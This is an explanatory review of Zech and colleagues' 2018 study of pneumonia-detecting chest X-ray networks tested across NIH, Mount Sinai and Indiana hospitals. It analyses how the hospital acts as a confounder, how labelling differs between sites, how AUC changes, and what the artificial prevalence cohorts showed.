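# Zech et al. 2018: testing pneumonia X-ray models across hospitals

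## The question, the three hospitals and the labels

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The images came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals than on new images from the training hospitals. The team also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it almost always identified NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH ones, so a network that recognises the hospital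 can make a good guess at whether an X-ray shows pneumonia without using anything in the lungs.

### What the networks had to learn

The study used only frontal chest radiographs (X-ray images of the chest). Healthy lung is full of air and looks dark. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung that can show as a patchy white area. Many other conditions leave similar patches, as Zech pointed out in a blog post about the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, and radiologists often disagree about which patches are pneumonia. A doctor also needs matching symptoms to make the diagnosis. The "pneumonia" label in these datasets records what a radiologist wrote about the image, which is weaker than a diagnosis.

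A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes an image and gives a probability for each label. It passes small filters over the image to detect local features such as edges and textures, and its later layers combine these into larger patterns. During training, a program feeds the network labelled images, measures how far its probabilities are from the labels, and adjusts millions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. These include the numbers that define the filters. Training doesn't restrict which parts of the image the network uses, so it can use any feature that helps predict the label, including one in the corner of the picture.

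Researchers usually divide their images into three sets. They fit the network's parameters on the train set and use the tune set (which many papers call the validation set) to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the score they report. A test is internal if its images come from the same hospital as the training images, and external if they come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Both kinds use images that are new to the network, so a gap between their scores is different from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on the images it trained on and badly on all others.

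The study's main performance measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a model might give two pneumonia images scores of 0.80 and 0.30, and three images without pneumonia scores of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The pneumonia image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.30 against 0.50, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it.

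Prevalence is the share of images in a dataset that carry the disease label. When prevalence differs between hospitals, the hospital can become a confounder, a feature correlated with the disease label that isn't a sign of the disease. Mount Sinai supplied just over a quarter of the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images but more than nine in ten of those labelled as pneumonia. A network trained on the combined images can therefore lower its error by detecting any trace of Mount Sinai's equipment.

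### Why the question arose in 2018

A year earlier, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford had trained a 121-layer CNN on the NIH images. *CheXNet* (2017) reported that the network detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The comparison used 420 NIH images, which four Stanford radiologists labelled independently. Because there was no separate ground truth, each radiologist and the network were scored against the labels of each of the others. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are positive) and recall (the share of positive images that the reader flags). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

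CheXNet's lead over the radiologists was narrower than the headline suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005, barely above zero, to 0.084, and the best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly above the network. The low scores overall also show how little the radiologists agreed with one another. On a larger set of NIH images, using the dataset's own labels, CheXNet reached an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia, well above the previous best of 0.713.

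All of those test images came from NIH, as did the training images. Zech and colleagues wanted to know how well a model would do on images from other hospitals, and they knew of no earlier study that had tested a radiology CNN on outside data. Recent work on ordinary photographs had suggested that even well-studied image classifiers do worse on new data than their published scores imply. When one group ran external tests on retinal photographs, the AUC varied from 0.889 to 0.983 between outside datasets. If a hospital bought a pneumonia detector because of its internal score and the detector did worse on the hospital's own patients, doctors there would trust it too much.

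Researchers did not immediately stop testing on images from a single hospital. Two weeks after the Zech paper appeared, the Stanford group published a follow-up in the same journal. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a successor called CheXNeXt with nine radiologists, this time using the majority vote of three chest specialists as the standard. For pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.851 and the radiologists' was 0.823, which was not a significant difference. The images again all came from NIH, a restriction the paper lists among its main limitations.

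### Three collections of images

The table gives the frontal radiographs that the study analysed, with the share that carried each label.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age (years) | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other matter) | 4.2% | 59.7% | 0.7% |
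| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 11.9% | 46.1% | 3.7% |
| Nodule (a small round spot) | 5.6% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015 and the Mount Sinai images from 2009 to 2016; the Indiana dates are unknown. The NIH collection held only frontal views, while the other two also included side views. Their view tags were unreliable, so the team labelled about 900 images by hand and trained a separate CNN to identify the frontal ones. It correctly classified 187 of 190 test images from Mount Sinai and all 102 from Indiana.

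The weak point of the design is that Indiana had only 39 images positive for pneumonia. If a model moved just one of them from the top of its ranking to the bottom, the AUC there would drop by about 0.026. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and that they may have missed real losses in performance there.

Pneumonia appeared on a third of Mount Sinai's images but only about one in a hundred at the other two hospitals, partly because the hospitals' patients differed. Of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded machine type, 80% came from portable scanners, and more than 90% of the portable scans with a recorded department came from inpatient wards. Technicians take portable X-rays at the bedside when patients are too ill to travel to the radiology department. All of Indiana's images, by contrast, were of outpatients.

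The share of inpatients at NIH is less clear. Its Clinical Center is a research hospital whose patients volunteer for clinical trials. When NIH (2017) released the images, it noted that many of the patients had advanced lung disease but did not report how many were inpatients. Zech and colleagues infer from the low pneumonia rate that a substantial share were outpatients, which is reasonable but somewhat circular, because the low rate is what needs explaining.

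### Three ways of making a label

"Pneumonia" also did not mean quite the same thing at each site. The labels in all three collections came from radiologists' routine reports, but a different procedure turned the reports into labels at each site.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, built an automatic system to label the NIH X-rays from their radiology reports. Two programs first searched each report for disease names. A second step analysed the grammar of the sentences and discarded mentions that the radiologist had negated ("no evidence of") or hedged (with phrases such as "may represent", "suspect" and "concern for"). A sentence raising concern for pneumonia, which is one of the worked examples, therefore did not count as pneumonia.

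Mount Sinai's images had no labels, so Zech and colleagues made their own. They labeled 405 reports by hand, trained a simple statistical model to predict each label from a report's single words and two-word phrases, and used it to label the rest. They describe their rule as more liberal than NIH's or Indiana's because it counted an image as positive if a radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. A report expressing "concern for pneumonia" would be positive under the Mount Sinai rule but negative under the NIH one.

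Indiana's labels came from human curators who read the reports. According to the review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*, annotators first separated normal reports from abnormal ones and then coded the type of abnormality.

Wang and colleagues' tests of their labelling system give some idea of how much these differences matter. On 900 NIH reports that two people had annotated, the system had a precision of 88.9% and a recall of 87.3% for pneumonia. On hand-labelled reports from the Indiana collection, the recall was 80.0% but the precision was only 44.4%, so more than half of the reports that the system marked as pneumonia had no such label from Indiana's annotators. The precision figure is rough because Indiana has few pneumonia reports, but it suggests that the two sites apply the label differently even though their prevalences look almost identical.

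Radiologists' wording also affects the labels. NIH's collection has 19,871 images labelled "infiltration", a vaguer term for abnormal whiteness in the lung, and 1,353 labelled "pneumonia". The Stanford group remarked that a radiologist who knows the patient has a fever and a cough would properly write "pneumonia", while one without that history might write "infiltration". The sample report that Wang and colleagues print for their pneumonia category describes infiltrates and consolidation but never uses the word "pneumonia".

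Zech and colleagues think that either patient mix or labelling could produce large differences in prevalence, and they do not try to separate the two. A looser labelling rule should raise most rates, and most of the other labels are indeed far more common at Mount Sinai, but nodules are about four times as common at NIH. Labelling alone does not easily explain that, so the patients probably did differ a good deal. A network trained on Mount Sinai's labels learns to flag possible pneumonia, while the NIH labels are closer to definite pneumonia. Some of any drop in its score at NIH may therefore come from the difference in labels rather than from how it reads images.

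### The model and its training

To keep the comparison with CheXNet close, the team used the same type of network, DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers and about seven million parameters. They started from parameters trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, rather than random values, and then continued training on radiographs. This common practice saves time because filters for edges and textures are useful in both kinds of picture.

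Zech and colleagues shrank every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, as CheXNet had done. This keeps less than 1% of the pixels in an original chest X-ray, which measures roughly 2,000 by 3,000. They suspect that shrinking erases faint signs of disease and so makes a network rely more on confounders, which often survive shrinking better. They did not test this by training at a higher resolution.

Zech et al. trained CNNs on three sets of images: NIH alone, Mount Sinai alone, and the two together (the pooled model). Each network learned to predict nine conditions at once. Only pneumonia was of interest, but including the other eight was meant to improve the training. After each full pass through the train set, the program checked the error on the tune set. If the error had not improved, the program cut the learning rate to a tenth, and after three passes without improvement it stopped training.

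The team assigned 70% of NIH and Mount Sinai patients to the train set, 10% to the tune set and 20% to the test set. They split the data by patient rather than by image because both hospitals had more than three images per patient on average, and a network tested on a second X-ray of someone from its train set could score well by recognising the person. The test sets contained 22,062 NIH images and 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Indiana's data had no patient identifiers, and for pneumonia the team kept all 3,807 images for external testing. They also used some of these images to train a separate network that predicts which hospital an image came from.

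The paper states that the study had no prospective analysis plan. The team had not decided in advance which comparisons to run or which would count as the main result, and it planned the work on recognising hospitals only after testing the pneumonia models across sites. This is normal for exploratory research, but a borderline P value here deserves less weight than one from a study with a registered plan.

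The team posted a preprint in July 2018 under a different title, which put confounding variables first. The final version appeared in PLOS Medicine on 6 November 2018, in a special issue on machine learning and healthcare, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI may fall short when analyzing data across multiple health systems* (2018). The code and the images from NIH and Indiana are public. Mount Sinai's images are withheld to protect patient confidentiality, so outsiders cannot freely check the results for the hospital with the most unusual labels and prevalence.

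## Testing each model at another hospital

Zech and colleagues first tested the two single-hospital networks, one trained only at NIH and the other only at Mount Sinai. They ran each on unseen images from its own hospital, then on images from the other two hospitals. Each P value in the table is the probability of a difference between the internal and external AUCs at least as large as the one observed, if the network's true AUC were the same at both hospitals.

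| Trained at | Tested at | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Change from internal test | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH (internal) | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | | |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | −0.055 | <0.001 |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | −0.025 | 0.580 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai (internal) | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | | |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | −0.085 | <0.001 |
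| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | −0.046 | 0.273 |

Each network did clearly worse at the other's hospital. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, the Mount Sinai network ranked the pneumonia image higher about 80% of the time on Mount Sinai images and 72% of the time on NIH images. Poor network design is unlikely to explain the drop, because the NIH network's score on NIH images was close to CheXNet's 0.768, and the NIH network's confidence interval includes that figure.

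Both networks also performed well above chance at every hospital, so they had learned something that carries over between hospitals. Zech wrote in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* that the single-hospital networks "did generalize", though with significantly worse results in two of four cases.

The paper's headline result is that three of its five comparisons were statistically significant. In the fifth, the pooled model scored 0.931 on new NIH and Mount Sinai images but 0.815 at Indiana (P = 0.001). The study had no analysis plan, so it matters that all three results would remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons, which lowers the cut-off for P from 0.05 to 0.01.

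### Why the Indiana results are weak evidence

The data don't establish that the two single-hospital networks performed equally well at Indiana, although the paper's abstract describes them as having "equivalent performance" there. A large P value means that the test didn't detect a difference, either because there is none or because the sample is too small to reveal it.

The precision of an AUC depends heavily on the number of images in the rarer class, here pneumonia. Indiana had 39 pneumonia images, compared with roughly 3,000 in Mount Sinai's test set. The NIH network's confidence interval at Indiana is therefore wide, from 0.644 to 0.807, and includes both its internal AUC of 0.750 and the 0.695 that counted as a clear failure at Mount Sinai.

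A rough calculation from the published intervals shows that the test at Indiana could exclude little. The true change in AUC could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.06 for the NIH network, and from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.04 for the Mount Sinai network. If the NIH network had really lost 0.055 at Indiana, as it did at Mount Sinai, a test with so few positive cases would have found a significant difference only about one time in four.

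The count of three out of five partly reflects where the team had enough pneumonia images to detect a drop. Both single-hospital networks scored lower at Indiana than at the hospitals where they were trained, a result equally consistent with a modest loss in performance and no loss.

### What the scores would mean for screening

The number of X-rays a hospital's radiologists would have to check depends on the decision threshold, the score above which the model flags an image, so it can't be worked out from the AUC alone. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme that aims to miss few cases, so they chose thresholds that gave a sensitivity (recall) of at least 95%. They then reported the specificity, the share of images without the pneumonia label that the model leaves unflagged.

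At Indiana, the NIH network had to flag 38 of the 39 pneumonia images to meet the 95% sensitivity target, because 37 would have fallen just short. Its specificity at that threshold was 0.182, so it wrongly flagged about 3,080 of the 3,768 images without pneumonia. Only 38 of its roughly 3,120 flags, or 1.2%, were correct.

Since 1.0% of all Indiana images already had the label, a radiologist would have learned almost nothing from a flag. The network flagged 82% of the images and caught 38 of the 39 cases, while picking 82% at random would have caught about 32. The benefit would have been about six extra cases and a group of unflagged images, about 18% of the total, with only one case in it.

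Most of this weakness was already present on NIH's own images, where the same network had a specificity of 0.247 and 1.5% of its flags were correct. The Mount Sinai network's specificity fell much more at other hospitals, from 0.432 on Mount Sinai's own images to 0.175 at NIH and 0.090 at Indiana.

The share of flags that are correct can mislead when prevalence differs this much between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 40% of the NIH network's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% at NIH, even though its specificity was lower at Mount Sinai (0.212). Pneumonia was so common at Mount Sinai that even flagging X-rays at random would often be right.

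Indiana's specificity figures are also less certain than they appear. With only 39 pneumonia cases, the threshold depends on the score of a single image, the second lowest among those cases. The published interval for the NIH network's specificity, 0.170 to 0.195, treats the threshold as fixed, so it omits this uncertainty. The dependence on one image may explain why the Mount Sinai network had a higher AUC than the NIH network at Indiana but only half the specificity.

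Later models do better on this measure, but not well enough for such screening to be efficient. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, compared published models on 12 datasets at 95% sensitivity. The best models averaged a specificity of about 0.37 across many findings, and about four in five of their flags were false alarms.

### The threshold moved with the test set

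Sensitivity was about 95% at every hospital because the team adjusted the threshold on each test set to reach that figure. This requires images whose correct labels are already known, whereas a hospital installing a finished product would normally receive a threshold chosen elsewhere. The study measured how well each network could rank images at a new hospital and how it would perform with a threshold fitted to that hospital, but it did not test a fixed threshold carried from one hospital to another.

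The paper reports calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of disease. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) describe the calibration slope as the slope of a plot of observed against estimated outcomes, with an ideal value of 1. The slope is an incomplete measure of calibration because it would still be 1 if every prediction were too high by the same amount.

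In the pneumonia study, the slopes ranged from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai network tested at NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH network tested at Mount Sinai. A slope of 0.047 means that the actual frequency of pneumonia rises by only about half a percentage point when the predicted probability rises by ten points, while a slope of 10.4 means that it rises by about ten points when the prediction rises by one.

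An example from Zech's blog post shows how this could happen. An NIH-trained network gave one X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put the image at the 97.5th percentile for that dataset. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If the 5% was accurate at NIH and the same evidence appeared in a Mount Sinai image, Bayes' rule would put the probability there at about 69%. A rule that flags only scores above 10% would not flag this image at either hospital, which is much harder to justify at Mount Sinai.

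These slopes suggest that a carried-over threshold would have failed, but they don't prove that it would have missed more cases. The difference in prevalence alone could produce slopes of roughly this size, and if only prevalence changed, a fixed threshold would still catch the same share of pneumonia images. Sensitivity falls when the scores of the pneumonia images shift, and only a direct test can show whether that happened. *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries* (Nazim-E-Alam, 2026) reports such a test on children's X-rays, in which sensitivity fell from 95.1% to 6.2% in one new dataset and to zero in another.

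### Why this is different from overfitting

Held-out images from the same hospital are enough to detect ordinary overfitting, because an overfitted network does badly on them too. Zech and colleagues used the tune set for this, and they note that a CNN trained indefinitely would do badly both at its own hospital and at others.

However, their train, tune and test images for each network came from the same source. Suppose a hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients, and the network learns to give that scanner's images higher scores. This rule works equally well on the train, tune and test images, so the usual procedure would not expose it, and adding more images from the same hospital would only confirm it. The rule fails at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

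### What could have caused the drops

The design rules out both ordinary overfitting and a difference in prevalence alone as explanations, leaving four others. The AUC compares positive images with negative ones, so having more of either doesn't change its expected value.

The first is that the patients differed in ways that made the task harder. Mount Sinai had far more images labelled with consolidation than with pneumonia, so at least 39% of its images without pneumonia showed consolidation, which can look much like pneumonia. At NIH the figure was at most about 4%. A network that had learned to separate pneumonia from mostly clear lungs would perform worse at Mount Sinai even if it used only the lungs.

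Labelling could have a similar effect, because Mount Sinai counted possible pneumonia as positive and NIH did not. Mount Sinai's labels also contained errors. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of the study (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), checked the automatic labelling against 122 hand-labelled reports. The automatic labelling identified 34 of the 41 reports that were positive for pneumonia and wrongly marked 7 of the 81 negative reports as positive.

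NIH's labels look worse. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared them with other groups' labels for the same images. Agreement on pneumonia had an F1 score as low as 10%. They concluded that labels, rather than images, were the main obstacle to moving models between X-ray datasets. Models transferred well for over half of the findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, but their performance on others varied widely. Cohen and colleagues argued that a change in the images alone should not have produced this difference.

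That argument is suggestive but doesn't rule out confounders. In his blog post, Zech reported early signs that networks relied on features outside the relevant organ more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart, probably because pneumonia is harder to see. If so, a change of scanner could make a model worse at detecting pneumonia but not an enlarged heart, even without any difference in labelling.

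The two remaining explanations both involve the hospital's equipment. Different scanners and image processing can change how the same lung looks, so a network may misread signs of disease that it would have recognised at the hospital where it was trained. A learned confounder fails as a predictor because its link with the label changes or disappears at the new hospital.

Comparing two networks on the same test images removes some ambiguity, because the patients and labels are the same for both. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network scored 0.107 below the local one, a wider gap than the 0.055 it dropped from its score at NIH. At NIH, the Mount Sinai network scored only 0.033 below the local one, although it had dropped 0.085 from its score at Mount Sinai. Much of that drop may therefore come from NIH's images or labels making high scores harder to reach. The local network is an imperfect baseline,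 though, because the NIH network was trained on fewer than 1,000 pneumonia images, about a tenth of Mount Sinai's number, and any local network's lead may come partly from local labelling habits or confounders.

These tests can't separate the four causes any further, because the patients, the labelling and the equipment all changed together. Separating them would require, for example, the same images labelled under both hospitals' rules. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied a different task, outlining multiple sclerosis lesions. With data from four centres and seven annotators, they could estimate the effects of labelling and image acquisition separately. They found that labelling mattered most when the annotator changed and image acquisition when the centre changed, though the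 estimates varied widely around their averages.

The same mixture of causes can also raise scores. Zech and colleagues note that a network trained and tested on noisy labels might do better on outside images that a doctor had chosen as clear examples and labelled by hand. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report that their NIH-trained CNN's average AUC over ten findings was 0.829 on NIH images and 0.893 on Vietnamese images that five radiologists had labelled by consensus. They attribute the higher score to the cleaner labels.

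A model that transfers poorly can still score as well at a new hospital as at its own if the new images or labels are easier. A confounder present at both hospitals can also keep the score up. For example, hospitals commonly use portable X-rays for their sickest patients, so a model that rates portable scans as more likely to show pneumonia could do well at both hospitals without detecting the disease in the lungs.

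## Testing whether the hospital gives away the answer

The pooled model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and NIH combined, which is puzzling because its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images in that test set and 0.733 on the NIH images. Its specificity at 95% sensitivity was also higher on the combined set (0.706) than on the Mount Sinai images (0.451) or the NIH images (0.234).

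The AUC for two hospitals combined can be higher than the AUC for either one alone because it also includes pairs with a positive image from one hospital and a negative image from the other.

### Counting the pairs

Zech et al.'s published results imply that there were about 2,995 pneumonia images among the 8,388 Mount Sinai test images and about 260 among the 22,062 from NIH. The paper doesn't break the AUC down by type of pair, but the breakdown can be calculated from these counts.

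| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of all pairs | Correct if ranked by hospital alone | Correct if ranked by hospital, then at the pooled model's AUC within each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.4% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | | 100% | 86.1% | 93.1% |

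In nearly three-quarters of the pairs, the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right using only the hospital. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half. The rule's AUC is the average of the 92% of positives that came from Mount Sinai and the 80% of negatives that came from NIH, or (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this baseline, which they added after outside review of their analysis.

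The last column explains the puzzling result. A model that first sorted images by hospital, and then ranked them within each hospital only as well as the pooled model did, would score 0.931, which is the pooled model's actual score.

Other rankings could reach the same total, so the match doesn't prove that the model sorted strictly by hospital. But the published AUCs imply that it was right on about 98% of pairs with one X-ray from each hospital. The same calculation gives 79% for the network trained only at NIH and 89% for the one trained only at Mount Sinai. Neither could have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, because each was trained at only one. They probably did well on these pairs because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and their X-rays showed more signs of illness.

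Pooling the data raised performance on pairs of X-rays from different hospitals but hardly changed it on pairs from the same hospital. Compared with a model trained only on images from the hospital being tested, the pooled model's AUC was 0.003 higher on Mount Sinai images and 0.017 lower on NIH images.

A radiologist at Mount Sinai needs to know which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia, and knowing the hospital doesn't help with that. A model that gives Mount Sinai images higher probabilities is right on average, and doctors also consider how common a disease is among their patients. But the combined AUC partly measures how well the model ranks patients from one hospital against patients from the other, which no one at either hospital has to do. What the model learned about these two hospitals also doesn't show how common pneumonia is at a third.

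### How easily a network can identify the hospital

This explanation requires that a model be able to identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network on images from all three sites to predict which site each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%), which had by far the fewest training images. The hospital also accounted for more of the variation in the image features than pneumonia did.

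One obvious clue was the small metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left or right. It appears near the corner of the picture and differs between hospitals. Heatmaps showed that these markers strongly influenced the network's answer.

The network could identify the hospital without them, though. Its last convolutional layer divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, and the team calculated what each of the 49 regions would predict by itself. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions per image each gave NIH a probability of at least 95%, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. Zech and colleagues suggest the signal may come from differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

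The region count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the earlier layers mix in information from neighbouring parts of the picture, so a region near the middle may carry traces of a distant marker. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, removed this doubt by training networks on only the centre of each X-ray. They used four public collections: NIH's, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Spain. With a central square of 128 by 128 pixels, out of 224 by 224, a network identified the right collection 99.4% of the time. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, too small to include a corner marker, it was still right 73.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and it distinguished the Boston and Stanford images from the NIH and Spanish ones 99.6% of the time.

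The type of scan doesn't explain it either. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used the same four collections but kept only X-rays taken from back to front, the usual view for patients who can stand. Their network correctly identified the source of at least 99.9% of the images from three collections and 89.7% from CheXpert.

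The outputs of newer models also contain information about where an image came from. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined 18 public models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier used those numbers to identify the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy and the institution from 37 options with 46.6% accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 31.9% and 20.3%.

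### Departments within Mount Sinai

Training a model on one hospital's patients and using it only on them may not avoid this problem. Zech and colleagues tested this on portable scans from Mount Sinai, training a network to distinguish scans taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. It classified all 5,805 inpatient and 449 emergency images correctly.

The team worked out why only afterwards, by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The two kinds of image were easy to tell apart by eye, because the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and they carried distinctive text.

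Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the department could help a model predict the label. It could have helped only slightly here, because so few of these portable scans came from the emergency department that ranking them by department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51. The result still shows that a single hospital can contain a perfectly visible confounder. A model would gain more from distinguishing departments that differ more, such as intensive care and an outpatient clinic.

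### Moving the pneumonia cases between hospitals

A network can be trained to identify the hospital, but that doesn't show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses this information. Compton and colleagues came closer to showing this by examining networks trained to detect disease. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features those networks had learned, even for hospitals missing from the training data.

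Even if a model's features reveal the hospital, the model may not use it to make the diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem for patients' race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. A network's last layer sets how much weight each feature gets, so the features can reveal an attribute that plays no part in the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that a model can use an attribute only if its features contain it, but that finding it there does not show that the model uses it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* likewise found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor measure of how much the model may use it.

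Zech and colleagues tested whether the hospital affects the predictions by varying how much it revealed about the label. They built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal prevalence in men and women. Only the split of the cases between the hospitals varied. The team trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on 3,838 to 3,960 held-out images with the same split and on all of Indiana's images.

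The AUCs in the hospital-alone column were calculated from the cohort design, in the same way as the 0.86 above. The other AUCs come from the study.

| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
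| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The internal AUC rose with the imbalance, whichever hospital had the extra cases. All four unbalanced networks had a significantly higher internal AUC than the balanced one (P = 0.002 for NIH mild, P < 0.001 for the other three).

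This is the strongest evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital an X-ray came from, and the two NIH cohorts are the most convincing part. When most cases come from Mount Sinai, a network could score well just by recognising sicker lungs. In the NIH cohorts, however, most positives came from the hospital whose patients had clearer lungs, and about half the negatives came from Mount Sinai, where consolidation was common. A network that judged only the lungs would probably have done worse on these cohorts than on the balanced one, but the AUC rose from 0.739 on the balanced cohort to 0.807 and 0.849 on the NIH cohorts.

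The size of the rise also fits this explanation. A network that sorted images by hospital first, then ranked those within each hospital as well as the balanced network did (0.739), would score about 0.83 in the mild cohorts and 0.87 in the severe ones. The actual scores were higher than these when Mount Sinai had more of the cases and lower when NIH did, as one would expect if real differences between the patients helped the network in the first situation and hindered it in the second.

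### Whether the networks got worse at Indiana

Zech and colleagues conclude that the networks' use of the hospital as a cue "led to poor generalization on external datasets", but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the networks used the hospital at all.

The pooled model's drop at Indiana is one of the three significant drops in the paper's headline result. But its score there, 0.815, was the highest among the three models trained on the natural data, and higher than its own scores within Mount Sinai and within NIH. The 0.116 gap between its internal score of 0.931 and its Indiana score therefore comes largely from an inflated internal score. Someone who had read only the internal score would have been badly misled about the model's performance at Indiana, but a hospital there choosing among the three models would have had no reason to avoid the pooled one.

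The artificial cohorts give a better comparison because all five networks were trained on sets of the same size and overall prevalence. The balanced network scored highest at Indiana, and scores fell further as the imbalance grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This suggests that the imbalance harmed performance. If a network can reduce its error by recognising the hospital, learning what pneumonia looks like reduces that error less.

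However, all five Indiana intervals overlap, because they rest on the same 39 positive images. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference. Comparing two networks image by image could be a more sensitive test, but the paper reports no such test between the balanced network and the others at Indiana. Its P values for Indiana compare each network's score there with its own internal score, which information about the hospital had inflated for four of the five networks. Specificity at 95% sensitivity shows no clear pattern either. The preprint by Zech and colleagues reports 0.048 for the balanced network, lower than for two of the unbalanced ones (0.102 and 0.167).

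The balanced network's internal and Indiana scores were almost equal (P = 0.88), but the Indiana interval is also compatible with a loss of about 0.09. Testing all five networks on one balanced set of Mount Sinai and NIH images would have measured the harm more precisely, because that set could have included far more cases than Indiana's 39.

### Cues that work at every hospital

Zech's post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows how a network might use portable scanning, a confounder that an external test can miss. Its heatmaps come from a network trained only on NIH images, so recognising a second hospital could not have helped it. Each heatmap compares the probability of disease suggested by each of 49 image regions with the average for the dataset.

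When predicting an enlarged heart, the network gave high values to the heart, but also to the word "PORTABLE" printed on the image and to the side marker. On a non-portable scan, the area around the marker lowered the prediction.

The pneumonia examples were worse. In the X-ray with a 5% predicted probability, the suspicious area was in the lower right lung, but two of its most worrying parts lowered the network's prediction. The bottom edge of the image raised it most. Another image had a predicted probability of 2.4%, higher than 88% of the dataset. The abnormal patch in the upper right lung strongly lowered that prediction, but the edges of the frame, the side markers and the word "PORTABLE" offset the effect.

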